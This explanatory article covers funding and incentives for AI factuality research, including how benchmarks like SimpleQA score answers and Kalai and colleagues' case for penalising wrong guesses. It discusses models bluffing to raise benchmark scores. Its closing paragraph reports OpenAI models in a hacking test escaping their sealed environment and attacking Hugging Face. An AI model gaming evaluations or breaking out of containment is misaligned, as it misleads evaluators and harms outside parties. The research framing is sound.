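# Funding and Incentives for Research on AI Factuality and Reliability

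## What reliability research is and who pays for it

Research on AI factuality and reliability aims to make artificial intelligence systems produce true statements and work dependably. Much of it concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. AI companies, governments and charitable foundations fund work on whether the models' answers are true. They also fund capability research, which aims to make systems succeed at more tasks or harder ones and draws on the same money, staff and computing. Researchers and funders disagree about how to shift more of these resources toward making output truthful. Some want larger grants, while others think changing how tests are scored would do more.

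### The main terms

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The paper illustrates its scoring with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, so a model that replies "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. A model can also reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining.

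Factuality is the degree to which a system's statements about the world are true. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's 2025 web post *Why language models hallucinate* defines it in nearly the same way. The van Dijk reply is a hallucination because van Dijk did play in that match. A model's accuracy is the share of all questions, including those it declines to answer, that it answers correctly. Its error rate is the share that it answers wrongly, so a model that abstains more often can lower its error rate without answering any more questions correctly. Whether it abstains on the right questions depends on calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 75% confidence, 75% are correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence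 and found that the models consistently overstated it.

Some researchers define "hallucination" differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, counts an output as a hallucination when it conflicts with the model's training data or with text the user supplied, whether or not the output is true. If a model's training data stop in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, answering with the Tokyo Games of 2021 is false but is not a hallucination under this definition, because it fits the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination, because it conflicts with the document. "Hallucination rates" from different laboratories may therefore measure different things.

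Reliability is broader than factuality. A reliable system consistently performs as intended, including in unfamiliar conditions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models by asking the same factual questions alone and as part of a more complex request. The answers differed systematically. For example, a model could give Einstein's date of birth when asked only for that, but fail to give the same date in an account of his life. One wrong answer also tended to follow another. A test made only of short questions will not catch errors that appear only in longer answers.

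Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs by examining its internal workings. An interpretability researcher would ask what inside the model produced the name in the van Dijk reply, and whether the model had stored Weghorst's name but failed to use it. An engineer in capability research would look for ways to make the model answer more such questions correctly, and harder ones on other subjects.

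### Why spending totals depend on classification

Suppose the engineer connects the model to a search engine. The model looks up the match and names Weghorst. Both its factuality and its capability have improved, because it can now do something it could not do before. The same benchmark can measure both. *EffGen* (2026) is a paper on turning small language models into agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools). It includes SimpleQA among its tests and lists web search as the required tool. The typical solution takes one search and one step to extract the answer. The paper presents SimpleQA as a measure of hallucination and factual accuracy, but a good score also shows that an agent can use a search engine.

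A project that teaches a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain is plainly reliability work. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining avoids hallucination without adding to what the model knows, whereas retrieval (fetching documents for the model to draw on) supplies knowledge it lacked. A project that gives a model a search engine could therefore be budgeted as either reliability or capability work, and so could one that trains a larger model. Wei and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones from the same developer on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

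This problem affects attempts to measure funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reviewed the titles and abstracts of 500 grants from the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research. The sample included 100 randomly chosen grants from each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. *Trust Issues* excluded grants that were not about AI and gave each of the rest a main research direction: capabilities, applications of AI, interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, or privacy. Some grants also received a second or third direction. A new method that scored better on a benchmark and was easier to interpret went under capabilities first and interpretability second. University computing clusters went under capabilities, although interpretability researchers may use them too.

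The analysts estimated that 10–15% of the AI money went to grants focused mainly on their four "trustworthy" directions. Including grants with at least a partial focus on them raised the share to about 18%. The analysts warned that the sorting relied on individual judgement. It also had no category for factuality, so a grant to stop a chatbot from inventing football results might have been counted under robustness, capabilities, or both, and the totals don't show which. The estimates are still of some use, but a figure for "reliability spending" means little unless the reader knows how whoever compiled it classified borderline projects such as the search engine.

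### What each payer can offer

AI companies have the widest range of resources for this research. They have money and computing power, own the leading models, and hold records of what users ask those models. They also build many of the tests. OpenAI made SimpleQA, Meta made HalluLens, and Google DeepMind and Google Research produced a corrected version of SimpleQA. Outsiders can send questions to a commercial model and study the replies, but most interpretability work needs the model's internal numbers, and for a closed model the company decides who sees them. The company also decides which findings to publish.

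Governments give grants and can pay for shared computing. They can also bring competitors together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, with the stated aim of driving public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities. Governments can also shape how others run tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for public comment until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes another scheme, in which NIST tests models on data they have not seen. The scheme begins with models that handle images as well as text, so its first results will bear only indirectly on questions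 like the one about Weghorst.

Foundations mainly offer money, and they have some freedom in choosing what to fund because they have no customers or voters to satisfy. They seldom own large computing clusters or leading models, and they have no record of what millions of users ask, so their grantees must work with open models or pay a company for access to its closed ones.

A single paper can draw on company, government and private foundation money. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by OpenAI staff, but co-author Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech had support from an NSF award and from a Simons Investigator award, which a private foundation grants.

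### Push funding, pull funding and scores

Push funding is money that a funder pays before the work is done, usually as a grant. Applicants describe what they plan to do, and the funder chooses among the plans. If a project fails, the funder loses the money. For example, in 2021 the researcher Owain Evans wrote a call for proposals on truthful and honest AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He invited work on definitions, benchmarks, and techniques that make models more truthful without harming their performance elsewhere. The techniques he listed included retrieval, training on human feedback, and teaching models to express calibrated uncertainty. He also welcomed interpretability projects aimed at truthfulness.

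In pull funding, a funder pays only for a result. A foundation might offer a prize for the first system to answer a set of unseen questions with fewer than a stated number of errors, or a health ministry might commit to buying any system that meets such a standard. Researchers bear the loss if they fail. The funder does not have to guess in advance which method will work, but it must have a test that competitors cannot pass by a trick.

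A benchmark can direct research effort even when its makers pay nobody. Leaderboards rank models by their scores, and developers quote scores on some tests, called headline benchmarks, when they release a new model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers in effect optimise for scores throughout a model's development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. If a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a version of the model that guesses will look better than one that abstains, and developers will tend to keep the one that guesses. Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA hoping it would give the field an incentive to train more trustworthy models.

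A benchmark's influence is useful only if the benchmark is a good test. A model can score well from memory when the benchmark's questions are in its training data, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this contamination as pervasive. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Computer Weekly quoted, warned that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

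### How SimpleQA sorts answers

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each of which had to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second person answered each question independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers matched. The question writers also tried each question on OpenAI's own models and kept it only if at least one of four replies was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore hard by design, and a model's error rate on it is a poor measure of how often the model errs in ordinary use.

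Another language model does the marking. It compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades.

| Grade | Rule | Reply to the football question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk", or both names with an expression of doubt |
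| Not attempted | Lacks the full answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know", or advice to look it up |

The choice of summary figure can change which model ranks first. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o was correct on 38.2% of questions, wrong on 60.8% and made no attempt on 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on 28.9%, wrong on 36.1% and made no attempt on 35.0%. GPT-4o would lead by more than nine points if models were ranked by accuracy, but Claude would lead by almost 25 if they were ranked by error rate. Wei and colleagues averaged the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted questions into an F-score, which was 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude. They also described a score that deducts points for wrong answers.

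These results are old for this field. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that some models came near 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. That same month Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, after finding wrong labels, repeated questions and a bias toward certain topics in the original. When they tested what models retain from training, the best F-score was 55.6. The question sets differ, but web search probably explains much of the gap.

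### Truthfulness as a separate goal

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was one of two papers from 2021 that did much to separate truthfulness from general progress in language models. It tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The best model in the study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by always answering "No comment", so the study also measured whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative. Within each family of models, the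 largest were generally the least truthful, which the paper explained by suggesting that models that imitate human text better also imitate human errors better. If so, increasing size alone would not solve the problem, and somebody would have to work on it directly.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) supplied the theory. It defined a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard because a judge can check whether a statement is true without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also feared that a system rewarded both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood might come to believe the falsehood. Since no system can be right every time, they proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that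 are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Specialised bodies would certify systems and rule on disputed statements. *Truthful AI* treated truthfulness as a research problem distinct from explainability and from alignment, the effort to build AI that is motivated to help people achieve their goals.

Since then, companies have built their own factuality tests and given their models web search. TruthfulQA has lost much of its value as a test. Bang and colleagues found that its questions had entered training data and that some of its reference answers were wrong, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports evidence of contamination.

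### Four views and five disputed points

There are four main views of what would now direct more effort to truthful output.

- Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already care about, so that a model no longer gains by guessing.
- The Federation of American Scientists argues that industry may have too little incentive to do much of the research on trustworthy AI, which leaves a gap for public money, and others would have foundations help to fill it.
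- On a third view customers will not keep paying for systems that mislead them and better models make fewer mistakes anyway, so that factuality needs no special funding.
- Advocates of pull funding would have funders set a measurable target for truthfulness and pay whoever reaches it.

These views differ on five points. The first two are how much governments and foundations spend on reliability, and how much of the research in laboratories and the wider field goes to it; if the sums are already large, the case for a funding gap weakens. The third is whether developers build different models when the scoring changes, which the case for new benchmarks assumes. The fourth is whether factuality improves along with capability, since if it does, ordinary competition may produce most of the gains. The fifth is whether interpretability research makes systems more truthful or only makes their errors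 easier to explain.

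## The view that benchmark scoring should change

According to Kalai and colleagues, language models still confidently state falsehoods partly because developers judge them on tests where a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. The argument appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment in April 2026. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers on the benchmarks that developers already use, and stating the size of the deduction in each question. This would cost far less than a grant programme and, if the argument is right, would also redirect work that companies already pay for.

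### How pretraining produces errors

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next word. The model picks up some of the falsehoods in its training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that it would make errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

Their main example is birthdays. No rule connects a person's name with a date, so a model can only memorise the dates it has read. When it has to continue "was born on" for someone whose birthday was not in its training text, it has learned that a date belongs there but cannot determine which one. A model that imitates the text faithfully will supply a date anyway, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

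Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate the number of such cases. The chance that the next item drawn from a source is new roughly equals the share of items so far that came up exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen, and it should get at least roughly that share wrong. The capitals of countries appear many times in the text, and models seldom get them wrong.

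The exact bound has some correction terms. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. Let m be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a billion training examples, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each, so 20% becomes 19%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the replies it rates as fairly likely and the probability of those replies in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. The bound is close to the best possible. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and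 colleagues describe a simple program that memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random when the data contains no answer. Its error rate is at most s plus a small margin.

A more general theorem covers errors of other kinds. Suppose a model is given a mixture of statements, half true and half random false ones, and the probability it assigns to each is used to sort them. By the theorem, the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts, again with small corrections. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said roughly, in a talk on the work, that a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will hallucinate. A model may sort badly because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK",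 it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting single letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, got it right.

The birthday bound does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Models often invent books and articles, even though most real publications appear many times in training text, including web pages, CVs and other people's references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

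The theorems apply to a model fresh from pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to remove errors, and the theorems don't rule out success. For example, a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The theorems therefore don't explain why confident errors survive the later training, which the paper attributes to benchmarks.

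### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose a question has n possible answers, at least one of which the grader will accept. The expected score from giving an answer equals the probability, by the model's own estimate, that the answer is acceptable. Since at least one answer is acceptable, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so the largest is at least 1/n. Abstaining earns zero, so the model always has a higher expected score if it gives the answer it considers most likely to be acceptable, however unsure it is.

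The best guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will score about 2.7 points and make about 997 false statements, yet it will rank above a model that says it does not know each time, which makes no false statements and scores nothing. A model with web search still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing conclusive.

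The proof shows which behaviour scores higher, but not that models learn that behaviour. Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary of the work that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models through developers, who keep the data, methods and versions that score well. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this step with an example but give no evidence about how companies decide. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. But OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy on this benchmark, so the pressure that Kalai and colleagues describe would have to come from many benchmarks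 together.

### Penalties and thresholds

A test can remove the advantage of guessing by deducting points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p exceeds L(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

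p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The *Nature* experiment used four penalties. The last two columns below show a model's expected score for answering at 60% or 80% confidence.

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

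A model that is 60% sure should answer at a penalty of 1 and abstain at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, even a model that is 80% sure should hold back. (The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the right figure.)

A test can also score wrong answers 0 and give credit of t for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. This scheme encourages the same choices as the one with penalties, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the credit version into the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues used the credit version in their main experiment because they find it easier to understand, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results.

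Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT once used them, as have India's entrance examinations for engineering and medicine. Hallucination researchers have studied them too, and some AI developers now report scores that include them. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, which amounts to a 50% confidence threshold for answering.

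Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the model has to guess how cautious to be. If the hidden penalty is 3, a model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure will lose to a more cautious one, but if the hidden penalty is 0, it will win. Unless a model is always right, no single policy is best for every hidden penalty. Developers would also argue over which penalty was fair. When the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely at 0 and hold back at 9, so the exact values matter less and could even be random. Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adjust behavioural calibration. An auditor can check for it by asking the same questions at several penalties and counting the right and wrong answers at each, without asking the model how confident it is.

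### The survey of popular benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard each combined existing benchmarks. The other two leaderboards were for SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. The four leaderboards contained ten distinct tests in total.

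| How the test is marked | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, or comparison with a reference answer | GPQA and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), Omni-MATH and MATH (mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks on whether the output meets set requirements | IFEval (following instructions), SWE-bench (working code) | None |
| A language model gives a mark from 1 to 10 | WildBench (real user requests) | Partial |

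Even WildBench may score a bluff above an admission of ignorance. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which probably covers "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, which can include hallucinations. The marking can also encourage bluffing because several of these tests use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

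Ten tests is a small sample, and two of the paper's authors chose it. The wider HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, and some give credit for expressing uncertainty. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the sample matches what companies advertised at the time. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results for most of the tests in the table. The sample is therefore the right one for a claim about headline benchmarks, although it reflects the middle of 2025.

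### The experiment

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues then examine whether the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models ran with default settings, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

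The method checks consistency by having the model answer the question twice, independently. The model is then given both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The idea is that the model will repeat a fact it has learned, but will tend to give a different answer the second time if it made up the first. The check takes three model calls instead of one.

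The researchers compared each model with and without the check, first with the plain question and then with a stated rubric. In the table below, each arrow points from the model's figure without the check to its figure with the check. The scores at L = 0 are accuracy.

| Model | No rubric stated, L = 0 | No rubric stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
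| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rubric, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rubric, the check raised every score, both at the penalties in the table and at penalties of 3 and 9. All the differences in the table are statistically significant (P < 0.00001).

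GPT-5 shows the trade-off most clearly. With no rubric stated, adding the check lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. The table does not list error rates, but that score is accuracy minus the error rate, so GPT-5 alone was wrong on 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 of the questions, and GPT-5 with the check was wrong on 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. Over the whole test, the check therefore resulted in about 300 fewer correct answers and about 1,300 fewer wrong ones.

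Whether that is a good exchange depends on the penalty, L. The plain model scores 0.49 − 0.44L and the checked one scores 0.42 − 0.14L. These scores are equal when L is about 0.23, which corresponds to a threshold of about 19%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere between about 0.20 and 0.27. If the penalty for a wrong answer is at least a quarter of the credit for a right one, the checked version is better or, at worst, nearly equal. The same calculation gives crossing points of about 0.30 for Claude, 0.41 for Grok and 0.53 for Gemini, so a modest penalty would have changed the decision for every model.

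Most of this effect comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the question includes the rubric. At L = 1, the check raises all four scores even when the rubric is left out. Including the rubric also changes how the models answer without the check. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's unaided score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. When Claude was told that abstaining would earn nothing, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so the answers it had been withholding were often right.

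Two smaller OpenAI models gave a similar result. In the *Nature* run, which used a different procedure from the one behind OpenAI's earlier figures, o4-mini scored 20.6% on plain questions, while GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and abstained on 63.2%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its low accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining, since it could answer at least as many correctly as the older model.

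The result at L = 0 with a stated rubric is weaker evidence than it looks. The ordinary check is pointless when the model is told never to abstain, so the researchers instead prompted the model to pick the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points in that column comes from this extra step, and the system that gained is different from the one that lost accuracy in the first column. A developer could still offer both behaviours in one product and switch between them according to the rubric, which is what the researchers have in mind.

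All four models were badly overconfident at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9. Without the check, they all scored below zero even though the question stated the scoring, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Telling a model about a penalty therefore makes it somewhat more careful, but most of the remaining improvement would have to come from training.

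The experiment covers one method and one benchmark of short questions chosen to be hard. It shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more truthful system over a less truthful one. It does not test whether developers who face such a rule build different models, though later benchmarks with penalties give some evidence on this.

### Asking for a probability

A test could ask the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right, instead of telling it when to abstain. The Brier score is the usual way to mark such a reply. Kalai and colleagues discuss stated probabilities only briefly and do not go through the algebra, which is short.

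Let q be the probability that the model states, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is usually a loss, (q − y)², so subtracting it from 1 gives a score where higher is better:

score = 1 − (q − y)².

Suppose the model really believes that its answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected loss from stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

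The last term does not depend on q, so the model can only reduce the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. The model therefore maximises its expected score by reporting its actual confidence. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. For example, a model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.76 if it reports 60%, 0.67 if it reports 90% and 0.60 if it reports 100%.

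The Brier score on its own has a serious gap, because it rewards honesty about an answer but not the quality of the answer. A model could give an absurd answer to every question, state a probability of zero and get full marks. Kalai and colleagues make a related criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, which reports calibration error next to accuracy. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

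If a correct answer also earns a point, the score becomes y − (q − y)², and its expected value under honest reporting is p². The model then gains both by finding the answer most likely to be right and by reporting its probability honestly. This score is also closely related to the open rubric. Suppose a test asked the same question at every threshold t between 0 and 1, gave credit of t for abstaining, and let the model answer whenever its stated probability q exceeded t. The average score over all thresholds would be ½[1 + y − (q − y)²], which ranks models in the same order. Asking for one probability therefore provides information that an open-rubric test would need many repetitions to collect.

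On those grounds, stated probabilities look like a better test than abstention. The preprint's case for abstention is practical. Many people ignore a warning of low confidence, so withholding a doubtful answer is often safer than labeling it. Stated probabilities can also sound strange in conversation, and the preprint gives the example of a model announcing that it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. A test of abstention measures what the user will see. But a benchmark need not resemble a conversation, and a test of stated probabilities could still help a developer find where a model is overconfident.

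### Why the authors would change the headline benchmarks

Researchers have already built many tests for hallucination, such as HalluLens. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more such tests would help much, and quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

They say this is because abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly every other test. They contrast this with some chatbots' former habit of opening every reply with "Certainly". One test for that habit was enough, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on other tests. Learning to admit ignorance may raise a model's score on one hallucination test but lower it on dozens of other tests.

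The GPT-5 figures allow a rough estimate of how strong this effect could be. Suppose a developer averages ten benchmarks and the consistency check affects each of them as it did SimpleQA. The check lowers the score by 0.07 on every test that counts only accuracy and raises it by 0.23 on every test with a penalty of 1. If only one of the ten tests has a penalty, the average falls by 0.04 and the developer drops the check. The average rises only if at least three tests have a penalty. For Gemini, which loses more accuracy and gains less, the number is six. The check's effect would surely differ on mathematics or coding, and a larger penalty would reduce the number of tests that need one. Still, the calculation supports the authors' view that one extra test is too few, and it suggests that changing some of the leading benchmarks could be enough.

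Changing an existing benchmark also avoids the work of writing new questions, and developers have a reason to report the new score because the benchmark is already known. Its maintainers could keep the old measure, since a penalty of 0 with an instruction to guess is ordinary accuracy, and publish it next to the scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The obstacle is persuading the people who run influential leaderboards to adopt the change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls its remedy "socio-technical" for this reason, but the papers don't say who would do the persuading or why a leaderboard would agree. A funder that pays for benchmarks could make penalties a condition of its support, though the papers don't propose this.

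### Objections

People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the answer to be, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use for this reason. A model could learn to be careful whenever a question mentions penalties and go on guessing in ordinary conversation. The company deploying a model can partly address this by stating a threshold in the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, such as 90% for a hospital's system and none for a quiz game. This works only if the model obeys the threshold, which open-rubric tests would measure, and it doesn't help people who use a model with its default settings. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions in one condition and 1.5% in the other. Tests of the default would still be necessary because a model's behaviour under instructions can differ this much from its default.

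The harm an error does also varies from case to case. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the load a lift can carry may kill somebody, and an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. A fixed penalty treats all these errors alike. The paper responds that people cannot agree on the true harm of each error, and that a range of stated penalties at least shows whether a model can adapt. This seems reasonable for a general benchmark, but the people who run a leaderboard must still decide which penalty comes first. In the experiment's stated-rubric results, GPT-5 alone leads Grok 4 by 0.50 to 0.49 at L = 0 and trails it by 0.18 to 0.22 at L = 1, so a company would have good reason to argue for the penalty that suits its own model. The paper also concedes that a model ought to judge for itself how serious an error would be. Open rubrics do not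 test that, because they tell the model the penalty.

Hedged and partly correct answers are harder to score. A correct statement that a birthday falls "sometime in autumn" is useful, but a test that requires a date will probably count it as no answer. A long biography may be marked wrong because one sentence in fifty is false. Kalai and colleagues call their own division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" and defend it as an improvement on a false dichotomy. That defence is good for short factual questions but weaker for the tests they most want to change. They name SWE-bench as a candidate, but a programmer who is unsure of a repair would usually submit it with a note about what might fail, and neither paper tests a scoring rule for that. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models answer the same question differently in short and long replies, so better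 behaviour on short questions may not carry over to long replies.

Three of the four authors worked for OpenAI, which the proposal affects. The *Nature* paper declares this, notes that one of the three, Edwin Zhang, has since moved to Isara Laboratories, and records no competing interest for Vempala. OpenAI had an evident interest in the argument, since its newer small model abstained more than its older one and looked worse on accuracy. The paper also puts much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole field shares, although a company can choose its models by error rate, and OpenAI wrote SimpleQA itself. However, anyone with the mathematics can check the theorems, and the results do not favor OpenAI, as Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 in every column. The questions and code are public, and the experiment cost $2,778.56 to run, so an outside group could repeat it on a small grant. The authors' ties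 to OpenAI matter most for the claim about how developers choose between models, because the evidence for it is inside the companies.

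## The view that public and philanthropic money must fill a gap

New scoring rules might make developers want more truthful models, but somebody still has to work out how to build such models and check whether they are truthful. Supporters of public and philanthropic funding think AI companies will leave some of this research undone, because the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A published method for catching a model's errors fits the economic definition of a public good well, because people can use it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

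### Why companies may do too little

Suppose a method for spotting false answers would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of five AI companies. Together the companies would gain $15 million, so the research is worth doing. But a company that developed and published the method alone would spend $10 million to gain $3 million, while each of its four rivals would gain $3 million for free. The five could split the cost at $2 million each, but each would do better if the other four paid.

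A company could instead keep the method secret and use it to try to win customers. The research would then get done, but users of other models would not benefit and outsiders could not check it. The problem is therefore worst for general findings that are easy to copy, such as an explanation of why models are overconfident, and much milder for work tied to one product, such as correcting the errors that a company's own users report. The argument implies that companies will do too little general research, but not that they will do none. OpenAI released SimpleQA, for example, and Kalai and colleagues made the code for their consistency check public.

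A false answer can also hurt someone who neither bought nor sold the AI product. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a job applicant, the applicant loses the job, while the employer who pays for the chatbot may never notice the mistake. In August 2026, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which begins with a real case of harm to an outsider, though the harm came from a cyberattack rather than a false statement. OpenAI models undergoing a test of hacking ability broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

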